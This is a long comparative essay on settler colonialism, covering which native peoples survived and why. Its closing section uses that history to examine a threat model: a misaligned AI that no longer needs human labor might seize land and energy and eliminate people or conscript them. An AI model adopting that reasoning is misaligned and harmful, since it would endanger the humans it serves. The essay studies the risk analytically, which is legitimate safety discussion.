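*Bringing Them Home*, the report of a national inquiry in 1997, estimated that Australian governments had forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970. The evidence for the lower figure is better, since 10 percent of Indigenous people over 25 told a national survey in 1994 that officials or missions had taken them from their families. Many of the 535 people who gave evidence to the inquiry described beatings, sexual abuse and years of unpaid work. The inquiry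 concluded that the policy was genocide, because officials had transferred children to end Aboriginal people's existence as a distinct group. Later in 1997, the High Court ruled that the Northern Territory's removal law had not authorized genocide. Prime Minister Kevin Rudd apologized in 2008.

Canada paid churches to run most of its residential schools, and at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended them before the last one closed in the 1990s. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which reported in 2015, had found records of about 3,200 deaths, many from tuberculosis in crowded and poorly heated buildings. It called the policy "cultural genocide", a category that the Genocide Convention leaves out. The commission concluded that Canada pursued the policy to end its obligations to native peoples and gain control of their land and resources.

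### How far the populations recovered

Native Americans in what is now the United States probably numbered several million before Europeans came. The US census counted about 237,000 in 1900, its lowest figure, and 343,000 in 1950. Census takers still decided most people's race then, so much of the increase probably came from births and falling death rates rather than from changes in how people identified themselves.

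From 1960, people increasingly chose their own census category, and since 2000 they have been able to choose more than one. The number who described themselves as wholly or partly Native American rose from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. Even very fast natural growth of 3 percent a year would have raised the number to only 7 million. The rest of the increase came from people who changed their answers and from new ways of asking and coding the question.

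Estimates of Australia's Indigenous population before 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than 750,000. Officials counted around 74,000 people in 1933, although they missed many in remote areas. The census count reached 116,000 in 1971 and 813,000 in 2021. Births explain less than half of the increase after 2016, and much of the rest came from people who newly identified as Indigenous. Some had hidden their ancestry when officials could have taken their children because of it, and others had learned of it late because officials had separated a parent from Indigenous relatives in childhood. The Indigenous population has been recovering in both countries, but more slowly than recent totals suggest.

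### What the survivors could later claim

Peoples who had survived could sue, organize and ask for their land back. In 1946 Congress created a commission to hear native nations' old claims. It could award only money, and had granted about $800 million by the time it closed in 1978. The law that ended allotment in 1934 also helped tribes set up elected governments. Since 1975 tribes have been able to run schools and clinics with money the federal government once spent on their behalf.

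Some Indigenous people have also regained land. In 1970 Congress returned 48,000 acres around Blue Lake in New Mexico to Taos Pueblo, whose people hold it sacred. A 1976 law let Aboriginal people claim land in Australia's Northern Territory, and they now own about half of it, much of it desert that pastoralists had never wanted. Some returns depend on donors. *Decolonizing Wealth Project Announces Indigenous Earth Fund Grantees and Land Return Guide* (Native News Online, October 2026) reports on a new guide that encourages philanthropists to pay for them.

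New demand for minerals is testing these gains. Truthdig's *America's Mining Future Echoes Its Colonial Past* finds that about one in ten proposed US lithium mines would lie within 10 miles of a reservation. Courts do not always help. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to revive a Nevada tribe's $208 million claim that the government had mismanaged its trust (Owens, 2026, *High Court Won't Hear Tribe's $208M Breach Of Trust Dispute*). That month the Standing Rock Sioux filed a new suit to shut down the Dakota Access oil pipeline (Wild, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access Pipeline*).

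In 2012, several Sioux nations bought back part of Pe' Sla, a sacred prairie in the Black Hills. In the spring of 2026, the US Forest Service let a company drill for graphite nearby. Native nations and local groups sued, and protesters occupied two of the drilling sites for a week. A judge ordered a 14-day halt on May 4, and the company left within days, according to Workers World's *Native Americans drive mining company off sacred land* (2026).

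## Why some settler states lasted and others ended

Native nations in the United States can win lawsuits and hold up a mine, but they cannot outvote the descendants of the settlers. In four African countries, native majorities took power from settler minorities or their colonial backers between 1962 and 1994. The populations of the two groups of countries looked very different (figures are rounded):

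| Country | Year | Group counted | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1960 | Europeans | 10% |
| Kenya | 1962 | Europeans | 0.6% |
| Rhodesia | 1980 | Europeans | 3% |
| South Africa | early 1990s | White people | 11–13% |
| United States | 2020 | Native Americans, including those of mixed ancestry | 2.9% |
| Canada | 2021 | First Nations, Métis and Inuit | 5.0% |
| Australia | 2021 | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | 3.2% |
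| New Zealand | 2023 | Māori | 17.8% |

The need for native labor did not create the African majorities. Saylor Academy's *Settler Colonies* says that Europeans in southern and eastern Africa could settle only in malaria-free uplands, while most Africans had some immunity to the diseases Europeans brought and lived in stable societies. Frankema and colleagues add that the United States might never have become a typical settler colony if its native population had survived in large numbers. But settlers who needed workers had little reason to drive a native majority away, and they brought much of it into their mines, farms and cities.

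### How dependence becomes leverage

The sociologists Mona Younis and Ran Greenstein have separately argued that black South Africans' role in the economy gave them leverage that Palestinians mostly lacked. Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025) summarizes their "labor incorporation thesis". South Africa's economy ran on black labor, so opponents of apartheid could disrupt it with strikes. The Zionist economy largely excluded Palestinians, whose national movement drew its main support from refugee camps and relied more on armed struggle. The comparison illustrates the argument but is a weak test of it, because the two conflicts differ in many other ways.

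How much strikers can win depends on how quickly their employer can replace them. Suppose a factory earns 1,000 a day after paying for materials and spends 400 of it on wages. A strike costs the owner 600 a day, while the 10 percent raise the strikers want would cost him 40 a day. If he can hire new workers in two days, the strike costs him 1,200, as much as the raise would cost over 30 days. If training them takes a month, the strike costs him 18,000, as much as the raise would cost over 450 days, and he has good reason to settle.

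### South Africa after the Durban strikes

For most of the twentieth century, South African employers could replace black workers easily, and the police helped them. In 1946 more than 70,000 African gold miners went on strike for higher pay. The police drove them back to work within a week and killed at least nine.

By the 1970s, South African factories employed many black workers in semi-skilled jobs, and it took time to train replacements. On January 9, 1973, about 2,000 workers walked out of the Coronation brickworks near Durban, where the lowest wage was about 9 rand a week. African unions had no legal standing, and nearly all strikes by Africans were illegal. The strikers refused to choose representatives, whom the police could have arrested. They accepted a raise of about 2 rand, far less than they had asked for, but the strikes spread to textile mills, docks and city services. More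 than 60,000 people had taken part by the end of March. The police made relatively few arrests, and many employers raised wages a little.

Activists and workers then built unions one factory at a time. In 1979 the government let African workers join registered unions, partly because it hoped to control them. The unions used their new rights to win contracts and recruit members. In 1985 many unions formed the Congress of South African Trade Unions, or COSATU, with about 450,000 members. It supported the African National Congress (ANC), which the government had banned in 1960.

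By then the unions could stop work across whole cities for political reasons. Around two million people stayed home during a three-day protest in June 1988 against a new labor law. The government had banned or restricted many opposition groups and detained thousands of their members. It also barred COSATU from political activity, but it did not destroy the unions. Employers needed someone to negotiate with, and the government could not imprison the workforce without shutting down the economy.

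President F. W. de Klerk legalized the ANC in February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela, its best-known leader. The unions remained important during the negotiations that followed. When talks broke down in 1992, COSATU led a two-day general strike that drew several million people. The ANC won the first election open to all adults in April 1994.

### Strikes, sanctions and the end of the Cold War

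Foreign pressure also hurt the government. The United Nations imposed a compulsory arms embargo in 1977, and the US Congress restricted trade and investment in 1986 over President Ronald Reagan's veto. The worst financial damage came in 1985, when American banks refused to renew short-term loans and South Africa had to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt. An uprising in the black townships had made the country look like a bad risk, so some of the damage from abroad was a result of domestic resistance.

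The end of the Cold War explains the timing of de Klerk's decision better than the strikes do. The Berlin Wall had fallen three months earlier, and he told parliament that the collapse of communism in eastern Europe had changed the situation. The ANC was losing its Soviet support, and white voters had less reason to fear that it would bring communism to South Africa. But officials had begun secret talks with Mandela in the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Union still looked secure. In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest mining company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the exiled ANC.

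The ANC's armed wing, founded in 1961, sabotaged power lines, refineries and government buildings. It raised the ANC's standing among black South Africans but never came close to defeating the army. Strikes and township protests did more to make the country hard to govern, and they gave business leaders a financial reason to want a settlement. Labor therefore probably did more than armed struggle to force the government to negotiate. Whether it also did more than sanctions is harder to judge, because strikes and sanctions reduced profits and investment in the same years.

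Even then, strikes could fail. In August 1987 about 300,000 black miners stopped work for three weeks. The mining companies dismissed tens of thousands of them, and their union accepted terms it had rejected. Because unemployment was high, the companies could hire replacements.

For generations, black miners gained little from being indispensable. They did better once they had unions, skills that employers could not quickly replace, and allies outside the workplace. Even then, a different government might have used more force and accepted the economic damage.

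### What settlers could do alone

In Algeria, the French army defeated the main attempt to fight colonial rule by withholding labor. The National Liberation Front (FLN), which had begun a war for independence in 1954, called an eight-day general strike in January 1957. Paratroopers in Algiers tore open shuttered shops and took workers to their jobs by force. The FLN survived because it could fight in the countryside, shelter in Tunisia and Morocco, and collect money from Algerian workers in France.

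About a million Europeans lived in Algeria, but they could not have fought the war alone. France kept some 400,000 soldiers there, many of them conscripts. In May 1958 settlers and army officers seized the government building in Algiers and helped bring Charles de Gaulle to power in Paris. They expected him to keep Algeria French, but he came to think the war was weakening France. In January 1961 a large majority of French voters supported self-determination. Four generals attempted a coup that April, but it collapsed within days, partly because conscripts would not follow them. France agreed to independence in March 1962, and most of the settlers left within the year. Spectre notes that they were French citizens with a country to go to, even though most were of Italian or Spanish origin. White South Africans had no European state ready to take them in, which gave them more reason both to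 fight and to negotiate terms on which they could stay.

Kenya's settlers were weaker still. Much of the support for the Mau Mau uprising of 1952 came from squatters whom white farmers had evicted or forced to give up their herds. British troops and African auxiliaries killed more than 10,000 rebels and detained tens of thousands of people in camps. Britain had largely won by 1956, at a cost of about £55 million. But in 1960 it announced that Africans would have a majority in the legislature, and Kenya became independent in 1963. Britain did not want to pay for another such war, and by then it was giving up most of its African empire. It lent money to buy out many white farmers.

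Rhodesia's self-governing settlers had their own army and air force. In 1965 they declared independence to avoid majority rule, and Britain decided not to use force against them. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique helped Rhodesia keep trading. The settlers also tried to increase their numbers. Spectre cites a 1970 advertisement in *Newsweek* that urged Americans to "Move now, before the rush." Many immigrants had weak ties to the country. In 1969 only about a quarter of white adults were Rhodesian by birth.

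Rhodesia's settlers held out for nearly fifteen years, but only as long as their neighbors helped. Mozambique became independent in 1975 and let guerrillas use its long border with Rhodesia. South Africa, which wanted a political settlement in the region, held back fuel and ammunition in 1976 until the Rhodesian government accepted majority rule in principle. As the war continued, the government called up white men in their fifties, and by 1978 more than 10,000 white people were leaving each year. Black soldiers and policemen made up most of the regular security forces, so the settlers depended on African labor even to defend their rule.

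Rhodesian raids had also damaged Mozambique and Zambia, whose presidents pressed the guerrilla leaders to accept a British-brokered agreement in December 1979. Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980. Guerrilla war and the decisions of neighboring governments contributed much more to this outcome than strikes did. Lloyd and colleagues quote the historians Caroline Elkins and Susan Pedersen, who credit internal revolts with bringing down settler colonies. Elkins and Pedersen write that home governments tried to avoid choosing between defending the settlers and withdrawing "by doing each in turn". France did this in Algeria, and Britain did it in Kenya.

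### Where settlers became the majority

Elkins and Pedersen describe the settler states of the New World as "born of a dual defeat". The settlers defeated the native peoples and also threw off or weakened the home government's control. After that, the British government could no longer hand power in the United States or Australia to anyone else. Settlers were the majority in North America and Australia, so majority rule protected their control there, while in Africa it ended settler control.

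Native workers in these countries could still win local gains by striking. In 1946 hundreds of Aboriginal workers walked off sheep stations in the Pilbara, in Western Australia. Their strike lasted about three years and won higher wages on some stations. White station owners depended on their labor, but most of the country's factories, ports and farms did not. The Gurindji later relied on supporters in the cities for the same reason. Māori make up a much larger share of New Zealand's population than Aboriginal people do of Australia's, and have had their own seats in parliament since 1867, but they too need allies to pass a law.

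### McNamee on the supply of settlers

A state can also fail to colonize land because too few people want to move there. In *Settling for Less* (2023), the political scientist Lachlan McNamee challenges the idea that settler societies pursue elimination relentlessly. He distinguishes the state's interests from the settlers' and argues that a government would usually rather tax or assimilate native people than pay to displace them. According to Hariri's 2023 review, also titled *Settling for Less*, McNamee expects governments to send settlers when conflict over a territory is too serious to wait for assimilation but not intense enough for them to try to eliminate the inhabitants. They choose areas with valuable resources or with borders that are easy to cross and whose inhabitants they consider disloyal.

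Rising incomes make settlers scarce. Free land attracts a poor farmer, but someone with a chance of a good city job wants much more in return for moving to the frontier. In McNamee's data from many countries, large settlement schemes become rare once annual income per person passes about $6,000.

McNamee's main example is New Guinea, because Indonesia and Australia both tried to settle it. *Why states colonize* estimates that each country spent about $1.5 billion over the twentieth century. Indonesia moved 300,000 people to the western half, at about $5,000 per person. Australia attracted only 1,500 white settlers to the eastern half, at about $1 million per settler, and gave Papua New Guinea independence in 1975.

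Indonesia's internal records also support McNamee's account of where states send settlers. In *Settler colonialism*, an Aeon essay, he describes how officials displaced Papuans and settled their land in resource-rich areas and, after rebel attacks, along the border. According to an abstract published by UC San Diego, the method compares changes in the areas that officials had reason to target with changes elsewhere. Settlement on the border increased after a failed uprising in 1984, and settlement near the Grasberg gold mine increased after its discovery. These patterns are much better evidence of the government's aims than its promises of development. But *The Great Divide* finds that many migrants also came on their own for work, and that settlers dominate the coast while the highlands remain overwhelmingly Papuan. In November 2024 Papuans protested against a new government resettlement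 plan, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia's new government pushes transmigration plan, stirring protests in Papua* (2024).

McNamee and Anna Zhang found a similar pattern in China. After China broke with the Soviet Union in 1959, it moved Han Chinese, the country's majority group, to its northern border. McNamee and Zhang attribute the resettlement of about 300,000 people to the break. In the western region of Xinjiang, the settlers went especially to counties that had Russian inhabitants and no mountains or large rivers along the border. From the 1980s, jobs in the eastern cities drew Han workers away, and the government could no longer fill Xinjiang with settlers. It later turned to mass imprisonment and measures to reduce births among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the region. A shortage of settlers may therefore help a people remain the majority on its land but not protect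 them from persecution. *Settler Colonialism Meets the War on Terror*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, discusses the work of the anthropologist Darren Byler, who also blames the pursuit of profit in Xinjiang. McNamee emphasizes security and gives profit less attention.

Israel is an exception to the income threshold, since it is rich, yet many of its people are willing to settle in the West Bank. McNamee argues that most of these settlers live within commuting distance of Jerusalem or Tel Aviv, so they do not have to give up city jobs. Gaza was farther away and never attracted more than 10,000 settlers, and Israel withdrew them in 2005. This explanation is plausible, but it means that rising incomes discourage settlement only where the land is remote.

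The historian Frederick Cooper (2024), in his review *Lachlan McNamee. Settling for Less*, raises a more serious problem with timing. European countries had been urbanizing since the eighteenth century, yet they gave up most of their colonies between 1945 and 1965, including many that had few settlers. Cooper thinks the Second World War and rivalry between empires may explain the timing better. He also faults McNamee for omitting Kenya and almost entirely ignoring Algeria and South Africa, where settlers had already arrived and the question was who would govern them. McNamee's theory can help explain why Rhodesia struggled to attract and keep white residents, but not why de Gaulle abandoned a million Europeans in Algeria.

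McNamee also questions how much native labor explains in northern Australia. The government spent heavily to bring white settlers there and turned to Aboriginal workers only when too few came. In his view, employers depended on Aboriginal labor because settlers were scarce, and Aboriginal people would have been eliminated in the north too if enough settlers had arrived. White workers demanded high wages on the northern cattle stations, which fits this account. But station owners had employed Aboriginal people since the nineteenth century, before most of the government's settlement schemes, so the failure of those schemes cannot fully explain the owners' need for workers.

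## Which explanation fits the cases best

McNamee argues that employers in northern Australia needed Aboriginal workers because white settlers were scarce. This suggests a difficulty in the whole comparison, since the need for labor seldom varied alone. Where settlers were few, native people were often numerous and their land less in demand, so any of these conditions might explain why a people survived. The table compares these conditions across twelve cases. Its last column marks how well the outcome fits the simple rule that colonizers keep people whose labor they need and remove or destroy those whose labor they don't. The entries are rough judgments, and some cover decades of change.

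| Case | Native density and organization | Demand for native labor | Replacement labor | Value of land to settlers | Settlers | Outcome | Fit of labor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico and the Andes | Dense; states | High | Little | Low at first | Few | Exploited; huge losses, but peoples survived | Well |
| Hispaniola | Farming villages; chiefs | High | Island captives, then Africans | Low | Few | Almost destroyed | Poorly |
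| Hudson Bay | Sparse; small groups | High, for furs | None | Low | Very few | Stayed on most of their land | Well |
| US Southeast, 1830s | Farming towns; organized nations | Low | Enslaved African Americans | High | Many | Removed | Well |
| California, 1846–73 | Many small groups | High on ranches, low in mines | Partial | High | Many | Mass killing and forced labor | Poorly |
| Tasmania and southeastern Australia | Sparse; small groups | Low | Convicts, migrants | High | Many | Killed or driven out | Well |
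| Northern Australian cattle stations | Sparse; small groups | High until the 1960s | Little | Moderate | Few | Early killing, then exploited, then often dismissed | Well |
| Fiji | Villages; strong chiefs | Low on plantations | Indians | High in small areas | Few | Kept most of their land | Poorly |
| Cape San | Sparse; small bands | Low for adults, high for children | Khoikhoi, slaves | High | Few, but spreading | Society destroyed, children captured | Partly |
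| South Africa's farming peoples | Dense; kingdoms | High | Some Indians and Chinese | High | Large minority | Confined and exploited | Well |
| Algeria | Dense; tribes | Low at first, high later | Some Europeans | High | Large minority | Dispossessed but not expelled | Partly |
| German South West Africa | Sparse; chiefs | High | Little | High | Few | Mass killing, then forced labor | Poorly |

The rule fits four cases badly. In three of them, colonists needed native workers, but other colonists, soldiers or the employers themselves destroyed the people anyway. In Fiji, the fourth, planters could do without Fijian workers but did not destroy the Fijians, because they could rent Fijian land.

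The value of the land is a better guide to who lost it than settlers' need for labor. Wherever settlers highly valued most of a people's land, that people lost much of it, whether or not settlers wanted their labor. The need for labor helps explain whether the dispossessed stayed nearby as workers, as in South Africa, or were removed, as many Native Americans were to land west of the Mississippi. Land and labor together fit the cases better than either alone, but several other explanations compete with both.

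### Disease and the number of settlers

Europeans may have settled where they expected to survive. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) argue in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* that colonizers built European-style institutions in healthy places and extractive states in deadly ones. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company's settlement, 1792–93, 72 percent of the European settlers died. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as a convict settlement because it expected too many deaths, even for convicts.

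The three economists mainly wanted to know whether secure property rights make countries richer. A correlation cannot show this, because rich countries can also afford better institutions. They needed an instrument, meaning something that had shaped institutions but had no other effect on incomes today. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. Malaria and yellow fever caused most European deaths but did far less harm to adults who had grown up with them. The old death rates should therefore affect modern incomes only through the institutions that settlers did or did not set up.

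Their main sample has 64 former colonies. In the healthiest quarter, where fewer than about 65 Europeans per 1,000 died each year, people of European descent made up an average of 32 percent of the population in 1900. In the deadliest quarter, where at least 280 died, they made up 0.5 percent. A death rate twice as high was associated with a score about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale of protection against expropriation. The economists estimated that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could eventually increase its income as much as sevenfold.

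David Albouy (2012) examined the sources of the death rates in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, and found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates borrowed from elsewhere. The economists used three rates from French campaigns in western Mali for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. For Mali itself, they took an epidemic that killed 49 percent of a force in two months and multiplied that death rate by six to get a yearly figure of 2,940 per 1,000. They based the rates for 16 Latin American countries on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico.

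The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died of disease much more often. The data used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor, which favored the theory. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for campaigns and for rates taken from African laborers, the estimated effect of doubling mortality fell from 0.42 points to 0.24, and he could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

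Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson objected in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2012) that Albouy was discarding almost 60 percent of the sample, although plenty of information existed on European deaths in the places he dropped. They accepted that extreme death rates were a concern but reported that limiting them, if anything, strengthened the results. In a 2008 *Reply* to an earlier draft of his critique, they had also denied that anyone could systematically separate campaign rates from barracks rates.

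Albouy's criticism seriously weakens the estimates of how institutions affect income. It does less to weaken the claim that disease kept Europeans out of West Africa, which also rests on the fate of actual settlers. But even a perfect measure of European mortality would not explain what settlers did to the people they found. Algeria's mortality rate was measured during the conquest of the 1830s, and within about a decade it had fallen close to those of the Mediterranean islands. Europeans could live in both Algeria and Tasmania, yet Algerians remained a large majority while colonists killed or exiled most Aboriginal Tasmanians. The score for secure property can also mislead, because Australia's settlers had well-protected farms on land whose earlier owners had received no protection.

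In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), the same three economists gave more weight to native population density. They found that regions with dense populations and large towns in 1500 tend to be poorer today, and argued that colonizers extracted wealth where there were many people to exploit and settled where there were few.

Doepke and Eisfeldt (2006), in *Colonies*, offer a model of why density would discourage settlement. A home government pays s to send each armed settler and receives a share τ of the colony's output. Let p be the output that one more full-time worker adds, and m the share of an extra settler's time that goes into guarding native workers. The government keeps sending settlers until

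s = τp(1 − m).

Suppose a settler's passage costs the government 8, the government takes one-fifth of output, an extra worker adds 50 to output, and guarding takes a fifth of the settler's time. He brings the government 0.2 × 50 × 0.8 = 8, just enough to cover his passage. In a colony with many more native workers, an extra worker might add only 30, and guarding might take two-fifths of the settler's time. He would then bring in 0.2 × 30 × 0.6 = 3.6, so the government would send fewer settlers.

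This helps explain why so few Spaniards went to Mexico. It cannot explain the removal of the Cherokees, because settlers in the model can exploit native people or give them rights but cannot drive them away. The model also predicts that settlers will extend rights sooner where native people are few, but Australian governments tightened their control over Aboriginal people as their numbers fell.

### Crops and existing systems of tribute

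Engerman and Sokoloff start from what each colony had in land, climate and labor. Spain, the first to organize colonies in the Americas, concentrated on Mexico and Peru because they had wealth and many workers. Nations that came later found fewer people. Planters bought Africans where the soil suited sugar, and governments attracted Europeans with cheap land where it suited grain. By 1850 Britain's North American colonies had almost 12 white inhabitants for every inhabitant who was not white, while its Asian possessions had 62,000 white people and 97 million others.

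Spain limited migration to its colonies and never approved a system of indentured passage. Engerman and Sokoloff attribute this partly to the Crown's centralized control and partly to the native workforce, which kept wages too low to attract poor Spaniards and gave colonial elites little reason to ask for more migrants. Disease is a weaker explanation for the cooler parts of Spanish America, where, according to Albouy, bishops died at about the same rate as men of similar age in Sweden.

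This account is good at predicting who would do the work. It is less useful for predicting what happened to native people, since the same sugar company operated in Fiji, where native people kept most of their land, and in Queensland, where they did not.

Arias and Girod look instead at how native societies governed themselves. They collected data on 454 territories in the Americas and asked whether rulers had officials who could collect tribute and draft labor. Their model predicts that colonists would settle fastest where such a system existed and take it over. If there was no system but the land held silver or could grow sugar, colonists would pay to build one. If there was neither a system nor these resources, they would stay away at first and later rely on freer, better-paid labor.

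Part of the reason is that people who lived in states were easier to hold. A farmer or craftsman with specialized skills had more to lose by running away than a hunter who could live almost anywhere. The encomienda in central Mexico fits this prediction, as do the supervised towns in Paraguay, where Spaniards had to create much of the hierarchy themselves.

Native political organization helped colonists get labor and tribute, but it got in their way when they wanted land. It did not always protect the people who had it. The Taíno's chiefs could not keep their people alive, and the Cherokees' elected government could not prevent their removal from Georgia.

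### Stock farmers and hunter-gatherers

Adhikari argues that commercial stock farmers were especially likely to commit genocide when they invaded hunter-gatherers' land. He defines genocide more strictly than the Genocide Convention does, as the intentional physical destruction of a group, or of so much of it that it can no longer reproduce itself biologically or culturally.

Herding could occupy land much faster than crop farming. One historian estimates that Queensland's pastoral frontier moved as much as 300 kilometers a year in the early 1860s. Stock farmers who sold to world markets had a reason to keep expanding, while herders who produced mainly for their own households had less use for extra animals and pasture. The settlers' guns, horses and racial contempt made the hunters' position worse, as did introduced disease and the hunters' small numbers and lack of stored food. Adhikari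 sees the market as the main driver of the destruction and native resistance as the immediate trigger. In Tasmania and Victoria, which supplied wool to Britain, Aboriginal societies collapsed within about 15 years of the pastoralists' arrival. At the Cape, where farmers had a smaller market, the destruction of the San took much longer.

The book Adhikari edited also includes Ann Curthoys's comparison of two industries in Western Australia that depended on Aboriginal workers. The cattle industry was harsh but left people some room to keep their communities and culture. Pearling destroyed whole groups by working people to death, breaking up families and taking children. So how employers used workers mattered, as well as how much they needed them.

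Robert Gordon found that after the war against the Herero in German South West Africa, officials and settlers spared the Damara, a foraging people, but tried to exterminate the San, who were also foragers, until South African troops invaded in 1915. German academics described the Damara as natural servants and the San as criminals who could never be civilized. Yet before colonization, others had valued the San as guides and hunters and regarded the Damara as marauders. The colony was also desperately short of workers, and farmers and mine owners captured San to work for them even during the killing. The colonists' belief that San labor was useless therefore did not rest entirely on what the San could do.

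Another chapter, by Tony Barta, describes how some Native people in the Indian Territory of the United States earned money by leasing reservation land to cattlemen. This peaceful arrangement ended when homesteaders arrived in large numbers and the government divided up the reservations. Leasing protected Fijians for much longer, which suggests leasing protects people only while few settlers want to own the land.

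Adhikari's thesis fits Tasmania, the Cape and northern California well. It was never meant to cover the Taíno and Cherokees, who farmed, or the Herero, who herded livestock. It also combines several explanations. Settlers considered hunter-gatherers poor farm workers, and hunter-gatherers could not sustain an army, so we can't tell from their destruction which weakness mattered more.

### Objections to Wolfe's division

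South Africa is the hardest case for Wolfe's contrast between peoples exploited for labor and peoples eliminated for land. The American historian Robin D. G. Kelley argued in *The Rest of Us* (2017) that white South Africans wanted both the land and the labor, and tried to break up stable African communities while keeping their members as workers. Kelley also objected that Wolfe, by leaving Africa out, made it seem as if Indigenous people lived only in the Americas and Australasia, and treated enslaved Africans as labor without a homeland of their own.

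Davies (2023) makes a different, Marxist criticism in *The World Turned Outside In*, arguing that Wolfe and his followers turned a simplified picture of Australia into a model for the whole world. Wolfe originally argued that elimination followed from the settlers' pursuit of land. Davies says later writers instead start from a settler will to eliminate, which they treat as needing no economic explanation.

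Wolfe answered scholars who resisted the priority of elimination by saying that their resistance "represents a settler perspective". That may describe some of them, but it doesn't show that they have misread the evidence. Lorenzo Veracini offers a better defense of Wolfe's distinction by comparing it to the one between viruses and bacteria. A patient can have both infections at once, and a doctor still needs to tell them apart. South Africa could then be a mixture, in which the pursuit of land explains some policies and the pursuit of labor explains others. This defense works only if someone can say in advance which policies each pursuit should produce.

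Indigenous scholars have objected that the theory makes settler power look complete. J. Kēhaulani Kauanui, a Native Hawaiian scholar, accepted in 2016 that settler colonialism is a lasting structure but insisted that Indigenous peoples endure too, and that their endurance needs equal attention. In 2019 the Yawuru historian Shino Konishi reviewed similar criticism by other First Nations scholars, who wanted histories in which Indigenous people do more than react to settlers. What Indigenous people did also helps explain what settlers did. Natal's planters imported Indians because Africans could refuse the work, and how hard it was to remove people depended on how well they fought.

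Veracini acknowledges that elimination can fail. According to Davies, Veracini has argued that Israel's military occupation of the West Bank preserves the Palestinians as a nation, and that granting them citizenship would have absorbed them more effectively. Davies replies that Veracini is judging events by whether they follow the theory. The narrower claim that settlers want land and choose their methods according to cost and opportunity is easier to test and fits the table better.

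### What twelve cases cannot settle

The table has five conditions. If each could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. No case combines many settlers who want the land, no need for native labor and a native state strong enough to resist for a century. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to rate labor demand as low where the people died.

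The cases are not independent. Sheep farmers from Tasmania brought their flocks and their experience of frontier war to Port Phillip. Gordon brought Indian indenture to Fiji after governing Trinidad and Mauritius. Nearly all the colonizers were European Christians who traded in the same markets and had similar ideas about race and property, so the comparison cannot show how colonizers from a very different culture would have behaved. The Griqua's slaughter of the San is a partial test of race as an explanation, but the Griqua sold their livestock in the same colonial market. Adhikari tried to include Asian cases but could not find contributors.

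Disease affects several columns at once. An epidemic could lower native population density, empty the land and lead employers to import workers before anyone decided to remove the survivors.

Governments also created much of the labor demand and supply that the table treats as given. South African officials did this with taxes, land laws and passes, and Gordon did it by keeping Fijians off the plantations. In both colonies, the need for labor, or the lack of it, seems to explain what happened next, but a political decision came first.

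## Would AI that needs no human labor keep humans?

Colonizers who wanted land and could get workers elsewhere often drove out or killed the people who lived on it. Some AI researchers expect a misaligned, labor-independent AI to treat humanity in much the same way. Their argument has four steps:

- AI systems become powerful enough to take what they want from humans.
- They can do all the work they need done, or build machines to do it.
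- They want land, energy or materials that humans use.
- They therefore lack the reason that colonizers had for keeping conquered people as workers, and they gain by taking what humans live on.

To say that an AI "wants" something here means only that it chooses actions that lead to it. It need not feel anything.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will ever become that powerful. Even if it does, extinction does not follow from these steps alone, because some conquered peoples survived when hardly anyone needed their labor. Fijians could rent out land, and many Native Americans ended up on land that few settlers wanted, under governments that found rations cheaper than war. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that nothing else would protect humans once their labor had lost its value.

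The step about resources assumes that an AI would not be content with a small power supply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, defends this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that its developer would consider it a failure and build another, because companies want AI that keeps working at hard problems such as curing cancer. They would therefore keep replacing systems that are easily satisfied.

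The history of grazing gives this some support. Livestock farmers who sold to world markets kept taking more pasture, while the white farmers of Ghanzi, who had little access to markets, left most of their land unfenced. But a company that has lost control of its AI can no longer replace it with a more ambitious one, so much depends on how ambitious the AI already is. Yudkowsky argues that even a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to serve it.

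### What AI still needs people for

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for what amounts to labor-independent AI. In a 2026 Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she imagines a plague that kills every human. Self-sufficient AI systems could keep the power plants running, repair their machines, mine new materials and go on growing, which today's AI systems could not do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that AI systems will be able to do so within five to ten years. People disagree about the date, and nobody has yet shown robots running a mine, a chip factory and a power plant without people.

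Even the buildings that house AI depend on scarce workers. Data centers need skilled tradespeople to wire, commission and inspect them, according to *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. CSIS estimates that the United States will need 140,000 electricians, pipefitters, welders and other construction workers by 2030. The Texas Tribune reports that a data center near Abilene offers electricians twice what a home builder's subcontractors can pay. The electricians' union says electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget, though this probably includes equipment as well as wages. The shortage of these workers could eventually slow construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*.

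As long as this dependence lasts, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running, so it has a strong reason not to exterminate humanity. But the dependence protects some people much more than others. The 140,000 workers in the CSIS estimate are fewer than one in a thousand American workers. Many others feed them, provide their medical care and supply their tools, but an AI that needed all these people might still have no use for most of humanity.

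Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either. Electricians in Texas can demand high wages because they are free to leave. The villagers Spain drafted to work the mines at Potosí were at least as necessary, but they earned a fraction of an ordinary wage and many died. An AI that controlled the police could draft workers instead of bidding for them.

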